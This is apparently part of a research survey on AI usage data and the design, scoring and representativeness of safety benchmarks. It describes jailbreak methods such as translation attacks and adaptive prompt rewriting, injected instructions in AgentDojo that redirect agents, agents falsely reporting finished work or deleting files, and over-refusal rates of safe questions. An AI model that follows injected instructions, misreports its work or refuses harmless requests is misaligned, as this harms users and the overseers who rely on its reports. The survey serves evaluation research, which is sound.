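Quick questions are the main use when counted by users or conversations, role-play when counted by messages, and coding when counted by tokens, and all of these shares are correct. Differences of this size also occur in real traffic. Anthropic found that, among work conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products, those about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many, a gap of at least fifteen times. The number of messages can vary as much for the same result. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt.

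A safety estimate will be wrong if it multiplies a failure rate per turn by a share of conversations. Suppose the model breaks a rule in 1% of role-play turns. Role-play makes up 60% of turns in the example, so it produces 600 rule-breaking replies per 100,000 turns. An analyst who used role-play's 5% share of conversations instead would estimate 50, a twelfth of the correct figure.

### What outsiders can't check

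Outsiders can test parts of these methods. Anthropic has published many of Clio's prompts and has run the system on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and OpenAI has released its labels for 100,000 WildChat messages. But nobody outside the companies can repeat the analysis on the private traffic. The company that sells the product also draws the sample, chooses the questions and decides which results to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that publishing Claude's most common uses could hurt Anthropic commercially, but they published them in the public interest. Another company, or Anthropic later, might withhold such results, and readers wouldn't know what was missing.

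Having a model label the conversations protects users' privacy, but it leaves outsiders with no text to check the labels against. The labelling model also often comes from the same family as the model under study. If Claude gives a user a subtly misleading answer, another Claude model may miss the problem when labelling the conversation, perhaps because it has the same flaw that produced the answer.

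Most rare uses do not appear in the published results. In a sample of a million conversations, a use that occurs once in 100,000 would turn up about ten times. Anthropic's cost estimate assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster, so those ten would probably either be absorbed into a larger cluster with a more general name or form a small one that the privacy threshold removes. Tamkin and colleagues accept this loss of detail in exchange for privacy, and they say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. The privacy measures may also hide clusters about public figures or organisations, where one might look for a smear campaign. Anthropic's internal safety version keeps such clusters, so the company may well know of uses that do not appear in its published figures.

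## How safety test sets are built and what they contain

Safety test sets are easier to study than private traffic because researchers publish many of them and describe how they made them. People write some of the prompts by hand, language models generate others, developers select some from real conversations, and testers make up the rest during the test in response to the model's replies. Most well-known sets combine at least two of these methods.

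### Prompts written by hand

Writing prompts by hand gives the most control over what a test measures. To measure how often models refuse harmless requests, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous for *XSTest*, such as how to make a weapon in Minecraft. They added 200 unsafe questions, mostly by changing a few words of the safe ones, to catch models that answer everything. Every prompt is a single English sentence.

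With its original system prompt, Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Llama 2 surely refused safe questions from its users less often than it did in the test, because most of what people type doesn't sound criminal.

To build *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote 510 harmful "behaviours", meaning descriptions of something a model should never do. Of these, 400 are text only and 110 include an image. A hundred of the text behaviours come with background material, such as a profile of the target of a manipulative email. Mazeika and colleagues included these partly because a search engine would help little with them. They chose acts that most reasonable people would not want a public model to perform, so the set mostly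 leaves out disputed cases, where the person asking might have a good reason.

The largest of the hand-written sets is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three contractors supplied its 24,000 English prompts to order (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). They could use language models for some of the work if they declared it. Half the prompts are for practice, and the other half are kept hidden for official grading. Each half has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, from violent crime to unqualified medical, legal or financial advice.

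The contractors wrote AILuminate's prompts in the voice of two imaginary users. One asks for something hazardous outright, and the other knows a little about AI safety and adds a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. Both are defined as malicious or vulnerable, so the test set contains no ordinary requests, such as help with a spreadsheet. Each hazard category also has the same number of prompts, so weapons of mass destruction count as much towards the overall grade as specialised advice, which people surely seek far more often.

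Ghosh and colleagues did only a light check for realism, in which fifteen volunteers each looked at 30 to 50 prompts, at most 750 in all. The researchers considered it almost impossible to use prompts from real, unknowing users because of privacy and the nature of the requests.

### Prompts generated by models

AdvBench, a 2023 set of 520 harmful instructions written by a language model, contains repetitive and mistaken prompts. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of them request bomb-making instructions and that another treats "eco-terrorism" as terrorism against the environment. It also describes a prompt from a different generated set that asks whether the user's symptoms mean cancer but lists no symptoms. Real users also omit details, but a grader has little basis for judging the answer to such a prompt.

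Repetition also makes a test less informative than its size suggests. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in groups of m similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, then

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the nominal number. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, a set of 520 prompts carries about as much information as 274 independent ones.

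*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is much broader than AdvBench, but part of its size comes from rewording. It covers 314 risk categories taken from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Language models drafted five to ten basic prompts per category, and people usually edited them two or three times. GPT-4o then rewrote these prompts in uncommon dialects and with appeals to authority, and people edited the new versions too. The set has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category, which suggests roughly six basic requests in three versions each. If results for the three versions of a request had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the set would give about as much information as 2,850 independent prompts.

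Because AIR-Bench is built from regulations, some of its prompts look like ordinary office work. In one, a bank's AI assistant has to decide on a personal loan for a fictional client with a good credit score, a kind of automated decision that several governments regulate. But Zeng and colleagues also required each prompt to make its risky intention clear to a human reader. This makes AIR-Bench less useful for studying people who hide harmful intentions, as they often have reason to do, and people with innocent aims who word their requests badly.

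*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier for harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals, along with data for training and testing it. This data is also mostly synthetic. Only 1,888 of the 86,759 training items, about 2%, are real messages from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The test set consists of generated prompts and replies that people labelled.

WildGuard's jailbreaks use tactics from real users. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 extract these tactics from messages that OpenAI's moderation classifier had marked as potentially harmful, then disguised generated requests with two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Perhaps nobody has ever used some of the resulting combinations. Tactics that evaded the moderation classifier were also less likely to be collected.

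### Prompts taken from real conversations

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the closest of these sets to a plain sample of traffic. Lin and colleagues started from a random sample of messages to the Vicuna chatbot, kept the English opening messages, and later added a second batch to enrich the set. Of the final 10,166 messages, 7.18% were toxic and 1.78% were jailbreak attempts. To save time, they let a classifier clear the messages that looked most harmless. In a trial, this missed one toxic message in 48.

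The set tests content filters rather than chatbots. OpenAI's moderation classifier of the time caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages. Lin and colleagues explain that researchers had mostly developed such filters on social media posts, whereas a toxic request to a chatbot can be a politely worded question. A set of invented abusive messages could easily have missed such requests. Finding real examples takes a lot of data, though, since only about 730 of the more than 10,000 messages were toxic. The set also includes only opening messages, so it doesn't cover conversations that become toxic later.

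OpenAI gets more failures per prompt from the set mentioned earlier, which it built around real conversations that its models were not yet handling well. It introduced this multilingual set as Production Benchmarks and at first described the conversations as representative of production data. In an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes them more accurately as "challenging examples from production data". Recent cards list the tests under the heading Challenging Prompts.

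Selecting prompts by past failure can exaggerate later improvement, because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing on each of 10,000 sensitive messages, and the developer collects the 100 or so that went wrong. If the same model answers those again, it will fail on about one of them and seem to have improved greatly. Many real failures are more repeatable than that, so the effect is usually smaller. OpenAI reduces the problem by publishing new scores for recent snapshots of its earlier models, so that old and new models both answer the prompts afresh. Selecting by past failure still leaves out failures that nobody noticed and kinds of failure that only the new model has.

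### Prompts made up during the test

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A human red-teamer reads each reply and adjusts the next message, as a determined user would. This finds failures that a fixed list misses, but the results are hard to reuse. Souly and colleagues consider one collection of 38,961 red-team conversations unsuitable as a list of test prompts because nobody had filtered it for repetition, vagueness or unanswerable questions.

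Programs can also adjust prompts. In a study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval built a tool that rewrites prompts based on the model's responses. Ghosh and colleagues report that the effectiveness of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one AI system were often less effective on others. A low failure rate on a fixed set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist someone who keeps trying.

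Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes in such a test, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial rather than a hundred. A second trial requires someone, preferably a different person, to start again from the beginning.

For longer conversations, developers often have a model play the user. Anthropic's multi-turn tests, described earlier, work this way, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists mental-health tests with simulated adversarial users. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates broader audits. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, an auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. These audits can cover many situations with little effort, but the researcher still has to think of the scenarios, and a simulated user may not write or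 react like a real one.

### Scoring the replies

A test set's scoring rule can matter as much as its prompts. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a claim that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. The replies were mostly vague or incoherent, and the full text of the bomb-making instructions contained nothing anyone could act on. Many earlier studies had counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model didn't refuse.

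Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts in six categories and a finer scale:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and specificity and persuasiveness are each rated from 0 to 1. A reply that complies but is rated 0.25 on both scores 0.25, while a simple check for refusals would count it as a complete success. On 1,361 replies that people had also rated, a search for refusal phrases overstated the harm by an average of 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale, while StrongREJECT's grader overstated it by about 0.01.

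Souly and colleagues included only prompts that the leading models already refused. This makes sense for testing jailbreaks, because any harmful answer must then be caused by the jailbreak. But it also means those models would get nearly perfect scores on the same prompts without a jailbreak, even if they fail on other prompts.

AIR-Bench gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous or evasive reply, and 0 for detailed help, even if the reply includes an ethical warning. Its main figure is the share of replies that score 1. Claude 3 Sonnet got 89%, and DBRX Instruct, an open model from Databricks, got 15%. A model that refused every prompt would rank first, though Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal.

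AILuminate grades systems from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires that at most 0.1% of replies be violations, while the other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system based on the best small open models. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts, a system that fails on 1% gets Very Good, and one that fails on 3% gets Fair. As the open models improve, a system can drop a grade without changing. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, graders look for a disclaimer and ignore accuracy, so a wrong answer about a drug can pass if it also recommends seeing a doctor.

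| Test set | Size | Source of prompts | Style | Categories | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Language model | Short harmful instructions | General harm | Varies by study |
| HarmBench | 510 behaviours | Researchers, from company policies | Harmful tasks, some with a text or image | 7 | Share of attempts that succeed |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 70% new, the rest from earlier sets | Specific forbidden questions | 6 | Refusal, specificity, persuasiveness |
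| XSTest | 250 safe, 200 unsafe | Researchers | One-sentence questions | 10 types of safe prompt | Full, partial or no refusal |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | Language models, with human editing | Detailed requests, often reworded | 314 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| AILuminate | 24,000 | Three contractors | Direct requests or requests with a pretext | 12 | Five grades |
| ToxicChat | 10,166 | Vicuna users | Real opening messages | Toxic, jailbreak | Whether a filter spots them |
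| WildGuard test set | About 1,700 prompt–reply pairs | Language models | Direct and disguised requests | 13 | Whether a filter labels them correctly |

### Gaps across 210 benchmarks

The review by Yu and colleagues shows that these sets are fairly typical. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they examined, 81% test only known risks their designers defined in advance. Another 33 look for new variants of risks researchers already anticipate, for example by automatically altering prompts. Only two look for failures nobody had foreseen.

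Pass-or-fail proportions are the main or only measure in 79% of the benchmarks. Of the 36 that distinguish levels of severity, only 14 justify their levels by citing a source such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. Most of the benchmarks (68%) use single turns, and 89% use fixed data. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative. Even if some are off by several points, most public tests consist of single messages about dangers that someone had already thought of.

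### What developers run before a release

The developers' own tests in 2026 are more varied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) has separate tests for challenging and representative prompts. It also covers jailbreaks and agentic use, including whether the model accidentally destroys data and whether it asks the user to confirm actions on a computer. The GPT-5.6 card presents Challenging Prompts alongside a forecast from deployment simulation, in which a new model answers real past conversations.

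OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, both to challenging requests from real traffic and to human red-teamers, and refused fewer harmless requests. The tests include severe cases where the danger lies in the wider context rather than in an explicit request, which a one-sentence prompt can hardly capture. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded the card's alignment section to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

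Companies' reliance on their own material also comes up in interviews. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. The industry participants said they evaluated deployed systems using red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks, and kept adapting their tests. Several interviewees didn't know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published, and only one of the five regularly updated theirs.

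Five people, recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, can't represent a whole industry. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, so teams that test for weapons risks may work differently. But their account fits OpenAI's switch to prompts from its own traffic. Academics may hear nothing more about a benchmark after they publish it, whereas a company with logs can see what its users do and where its model fails.

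### The case for fixed public sets

Outsiders can't rerun a company's private tests, and two companies' private tests can't show whose model is safer. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation setups in papers on automated red-teaming that came before their benchmark, HarmBench. Even the length at which testers cut off the model's reply could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes that length and the list of behaviours so that researchers can compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. One person interviewed by Li and colleagues valued public benchmarks as a way to hold developers accountable without relying on the developers' own work.

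A fixed set is also quick and cheap to rerun. Souly and colleagues can run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all of StrongREJECT in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. This lets researchers check an old result or measure the effect of a single change to a model.

Public sets also cover the rare, severe harms that samples of real traffic tend to miss. AILuminate's official set, for example, has 1,000 prompts about weapons of mass destruction.

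Comparing models that rarely fail takes more prompts than many public test sets contain. Kaur calculates that if one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kaur puts the chance at only about 19% with HarmBench's 400 text behaviours. But a gap like the one between Claude 3 Sonnet and DBRX on AIR-Bench is far too large to be due to chance.

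Publishing a test can make it less reliable, because later models may be trained on its prompts. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees considered a prompt valid only until someone shared it, and gave each published dataset an estimated expiry date. AILuminate's hidden set is a reasonable compromise. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts to show what the test is like, keeps the official prompts secret, and holds others in reserve in case models start to do suspiciously well on the old ones.

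## What people use AI assistants for, 2023 to 2026

People mostly use AI assistants for help with writing, information, everyday problems and software. Between 2023 and 2026, personal use of ChatGPT grew faster than work use, and a lot of programming moved from chat windows to agents, in which a model uses tools over many steps to complete a task. The move to agents matters more for safety testing because an agent can delete the wrong files or falsely report that it has finished a job, and single-question tests are unlikely to reveal either problem.

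### Two datasets from the same period

LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat give very different impressions of how much people used chatbots for programming in 2023 and early 2024. Zheng and colleagues sorted the user prompts from 100,000 random English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M into 20 clusters. Five clusters were about coding and software, and the researchers say these contained most of the questions. Three were about unsafe topics, and the rest covered subjects such as general knowledge, business and writing help.

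Coding looks like a minor use in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). A classifier labelled 61.9% of the opening messages from 1,000 English conversations as assisting or creative writing, 13.6% as analysis or explaining decisions, and 6.7% as coding.

Most of this disagreement probably comes from the methods. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both datasets and on Claude.ai, coding made up 15–25% of conversations in all three. That is at least twice the 6.7% that Zhao and colleagues found in WildChat, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M it is well short of a majority. Chance would rarely move the 6.7% figure by more than about 1.5 percentage points, even in a sample of only 1,000.

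Zheng and colleagues included follow-up messages, so a debugging session with ten messages could count ten times, whereas the WildChat team counted only the first message of each conversation. Zheng and colleagues also dropped prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, which removes greetings and thanks but also long documents that people paste in for editing. The largest WildChat category is vague, since almost any request could count as "assisting".

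Some of the difference between WildChat and LMSYS is real. Clio found that many WildChat users asked for prompts to paste into image generators, which the classifier presumably counted as writing. In more of the LMSYS conversations, users were testing what a model could or would do.

### Chat from 2024 to 2026

Tamkin and colleagues found that web and mobile app development was the largest category of use on Claude.ai's free and Pro plans in October 2024, making up over 10% of a million conversations. Writing, research and education each accounted for 6–10%.

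Programming is much less common on ChatGPT's personal plans. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that it made up 4.2% of messages between May 2024 and June 2025, less than half the share of requests for tutoring or teaching (10.2%). The table shows their main topics. "Practical guidance" is advice tailored to the user, such as a workout plan, while "seeking information" means asking for facts that would be the same for anyone. Because total messages grew slightly more than fivefold over the year, the last two columns convert the shares into approximate message counts.

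| Topic | Share, July 2024 | Share, July 2025 | Messages, July 2024 (total = 100) | Messages, July 2025 (total = 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 29 | 145 |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 36 | 120 |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 14 | 120 |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 12 | 25 |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | 2 | 35 |

Technical help's share of messages fell by more than half, but the number of technical messages roughly doubled. Work messages also fell as a share of the total, from 47% in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025, while their number more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Non-work messages grew eightfold.

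Chatterji and colleagues also classified what people wanted from each message. Users sought information or advice in about 49% of messages, wanted ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task in 40%, and expressed a view or feeling without wanting either in 11%. Among work messages, 56% were requests to produce something or perform a task.

Use of personal plans had changed little, broadly, by 2026. The balance between work and other uses continued its earlier trend in the first quarter, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Practical guidance, writing and information seeking were still the leading uses in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August. OpenAI calls multimedia the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages, but its share was already just over 7% in July 2025. The share may have dipped in between, since OpenAI describes a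 steady rise only since the start of 2026.

Claude's users are more technical. Anthropic found that tasks typical of computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in a week of February 2026. 42% of conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, so about 46% were for work if every conversation received one of these three labels.

The June edition of the Economic Index classifies conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), while code and technical work made up about a sixth. That is half the February share for computing tasks, but programming did not necessarily halve, because someone who asks why a program crashes has a computing task but may receive only an explanation.

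The mix of uses can change with the day of the week and the time of year. Anthropic found that personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A developer who samples conversations from a few weekdays in spring may get too many work tasks, such as invoices, and too few personal ones, such as medical questions.

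### The growth of agents

Chat data miss much of what programs and agents do with the same models. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses of its API were automated, meaning that Claude completed a task with little input from a person. The figure for Claude.ai was about 50%. The split on Claude.ai has stayed fairly even since then. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, users worked with Claude in 52% of conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026.

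Automation in the API fell sharply over those months, even though agents were spreading. PPC Land attributes the fall to how workflows are classified. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. The label on one call may be a poor measure of how much of the whole job the user handed over.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming grew from about 11% of tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to more than half late in the year. Long agent sessions use many tokens, so the number of programming requests probably grew less than the token share implies.

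Johnston, Holtz and colleagues measured the use of OpenAI's Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). Its weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Fewer than 1% of people active on OpenAI's personal plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but it produced 16.5% of the output tokens on those plans. Among organisations' accounts, 17.3% of users produced 63.3% of the output tokens through Codex.

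People still use coding agents mostly for software work, but a shrinking share of that work is fixing code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 by their main purpose. Over the whole period, 26% of sessions were for fixing something broken, 25% for building something new, 17% for operating software (such as deploying or configuring it), and 5% for testing code or coordinating other agents. During those months, the share for fixing fell from 33% to 19%, the share for operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for data analysis and writing roughly doubled to about 20%.

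Claude Cowork brings agents to office jobs beyond software development. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* sorts 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 into 20 kinds of work, the largest being business processes and operations. According to the technology news site The Decoder, that category and text-based work together make up about half of all use, while software development makes up only a small share.

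### How long and how independently agents work

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Only the longest turns got much longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then declined somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

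Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when needed. This seems plausible, though people who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start.

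The jobs people give agents are also getting bigger. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request from a small sample of Codex users on personal plans. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. One such request in a month is enough for a user to be counted, so these percentages are not shares of all requests, and people who send more requests are more likely to be counted.

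### Why the mix changed

Total traffic can shift because existing users start doing new things, new users arrive, or a new product takes over some of the work. Each cause has different implications for a developer who wants to keep a test set up to date.

Work's share of ChatGPT use fell mostly because existing users changed how they used it. Chatterji and colleagues tracked users grouped by sign-up date and found that non-work use grew within every group. The earliest group's trend was very close to the overall trend. Later groups used ChatGPT more for personal purposes, but that difference accounts for less of the change.

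OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people send 50% more ChatGPT messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can't fall even if they settle into a narrow routine.

New users explain more of the change on Claude.ai, though probably not all of it. Personal use rose from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic cites winter holidays and an influx of casual users. If the other uses had kept their relative sizes, the fall in coursework would have raised personal use to roughly 38%, which leaves about four percentage points for other causes. The newest users devote 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for those who signed up a year earlier. Because that gap is only six points, new users would have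 had to replace a very large part of the user base to account for all four, so existing users' conversations probably became more personal too.

A use can seem to decline when people move it to a new product. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, in relative terms. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that technical help's share of ChatGPT use fell partly for the same reason. A developer who looked only at chat logs might conclude that coding had become less important and remove it from the tests while coding agents were becoming able to do more damage.

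The product also affects how much people delegate. Anthropic rated how much people left to Claude's judgment on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more on the same kinds of output, and the rest because they used Claude Code for different kinds. Most of the gap remained in a comparison limited to Sonnet models. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model, but the comparison doesn't rule out that people who choose Claude Code are already more willing to delegate.

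### Failures that need more than one question

Chat tests check only what a model writes, so they can miss the mistakes agents often make in their actions. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete the only copy of someone's holiday photos. The request is harmless, and every sentence in the agent's reply may be harmless too. To find the failure, a tester has to give the agent some files and check which ones are left.

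Risk also rises with the number of actions in a session. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and each prompt sets off around ten actions, for a total of roughly 40. If each action had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing damage (an invented figure), about 4% of sessions would include at least one damaging action. Real mistakes probably cluster in certain sessions, which would lower that percentage. Even so, a test that stops after one action would miss most of the sessions that go wrong.

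False reports of completion are hard to catch even with the whole transcript. Anthropic used a classifier to rate whether Claude Code users achieved what they wanted. Among sessions where the user seemed to have at least intermediate expertise, it rated 91–92% at least partly successful, but only 28–33% met a stricter standard that required full success and firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Many of the remaining sessions may have gone well, but if an agent falsely reported finishing the work in one of them, a grader reading only the transcript might well believe it.

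Most agent actions carry little risk. In a sample of almost a million tool calls through Anthropic's API, Claude judged 0.8%, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest-looking actions, including apparent data theft, were safety tests. An analyst who mistakes these tests for ordinary use will overestimate how often agents do dangerous work.

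### How closely agentic safety tests match real use

Developers have begun to test for these failures, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Public tests now go beyond single questions, but they still differ a lot from the tasks people give agents.

*AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The agent has to carry out several steps with simulated tools, which tests whether a model that refuses harmful questions also refuses to carry out harmful tasks. The danger still comes from the user's request, so the benchmark does not measure how often an agent damages something while doing a legitimate task.

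*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, starts from 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. Its attacks are instructions hidden in the material the agent reads, such as an email telling the agent to send money elsewhere. The user has no harmful intent, like most real users, but none of the four settings is software development.

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing for accidental damage. Its 144 test cases give an agent instructions that leave out something important, and a language model simulates the tools. Ruan and colleagues deliberately chose high-stakes tools, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often agents fail in everyday work.

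| Tests and real use | Main tasks | Share of software work | Source of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Fraud, cybercrime, harassment and other misuse | Mostly limited to cybercrime | Malicious user |
| AgentDojo | Office work, Slack, travel, banking | None | Instructions hidden by an attacker |
| Ruan and colleagues' test cases | Email, banking, computer terminals, smart-home devices and others | Some | Incomplete instructions and the agent's own mistakes |
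| Real API tool calls, late 2025 to early 2026 | Software, then small shares of customer service, sales, finance and others | Nearly 50% | Mostly low-risk actions |
| Real Claude Code sessions, October 2025 to April 2026 | Building, fixing and operating software | At least 73% of sessions | Not measured |

Some mismatch is reasonable, since a bank transfer is worth testing even if few agents make one. AgentDojo's office tasks resemble the work people now do in Cowork. But none of the three sets can provide a failure rate for the long software jobs that make up much of real agent use.

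Pre-release safety tests also leave out most of what users do during a job. Johnston and colleagues point out that users make many corrections in the real coding sessions in SWE-chat, and that these sessions often differ from benchmark-style tests. In their own Codex data, the first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, which suggests that people start with a large job and then refine it. Leaving out the later messages could bias a test in either direction. A user may stop an agent before it deletes something, or may push it into a shortcut with a hurried "just make it work".

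## Fiction and role-play in real requests

Estimates of how much people use chatbots for fiction run from under 2% of messages on ChatGPT's personal plans to about a third of English conversations in WildChat. Part of this gap reflects real differences between the services' users. The rest comes from how researchers define fiction and how much weight they give to people who request it constantly. Most people who ask for a story just want the story, but safety tests mostly use stories to disguise harmful requests.

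### Estimates from WildChat

Researchers have made at least five different estimates from WildChat alone. The highest, 61.9%, comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose category also covers "assisting".

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study of the web data used to train AI models, uses clearer categories. Its researchers sorted 100 WildChat conversations by hand, then used GPT-4o to label 1,000. Over 30% of conversations included a request for creative work such as stories, role-play or poetry. The study lists sexual role-play separately, at 12%.

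The Washington Post's 2024 analysis of WildChat found a lower share. Willison (2024), in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, reports that 21% of a random sample of 458 was creative writing and role-play. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the difference. According to VICE, 7% of conversations were attempts to get sexual content. The Post looked only at English conversations and narrowed nearly 200,000 to nearly 40,000 for its final analysis, according to an extract in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?* If that step removed many repeated requests from the same people, it probably lowered the creative share.

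These figures depend heavily on how repeat users are counted. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that 34% of the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat-1M include a request for fiction, but only 7.1% do when one conversation per user is counted. About 2% of the users who requested fiction account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The most prolific of them started nearly the same fan fiction story thousands of times over several months.

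A developer who wants to know what share of a model's replies will be fiction needs a figure like the 34%, while the 7.1% is closer to the share of people interested in fiction. A test set drawn at random from the raw conversations would contain many near-copies of a few people's stories.

The same study shows that two methods can produce similar totals while counting different conversations. A search for words such as "story" and "script" flagged 35% of conversations, and the language model flagged 34%. But the two sets overlapped by only about half, partly because programmers also write scripts.

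In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) found story requests in 10.8% of 2.56 million English prompts from the larger WildChat-4.8M. They counted prompts of at least 20 words rather than conversations, and their definition was narrower than "anything imaginative". In a check of 100 prompts, their model found every story request, but 22% of the prompts it labelled as story requests were not. If that error rate holds across the dataset, the true share is closer to 8%.

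### Estimates from other services

Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.4% of messages on ChatGPT's personal plans as fiction writing and 0.4% as games and role-play. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, these together would be nearly 50 million messages a day. The true share may be higher, because they assigned each message only one topic. A request to improve a chapter of a novel could count as editing, which made up 10.6% of messages. They had no separate topic for sexual content, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that companies may include erotic conversations in broader categories.

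Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%. These figures exclude requests for stories, because Anthropic first removed conversations whose main purpose was to produce content. It then kept role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages. The count would therefore include a love story that a user acted out with Claude line by line, but not the same story requested in a single prompt.

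Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) explains the exclusion. The study was about emotional interactions, and a trial on WildChat had turned up many requests to write or edit fiction, as well as advertisements for coaching businesses. Human raters agreed with Claude's decisions about what counted as content creation 93.9% of the time. A 6% error rate would affect about 270,000 of the 4.46 million conversations in the sample, whereas 0.1% of the sample is only about 4,500. So romantic role-play was surely rare on Claude.ai, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

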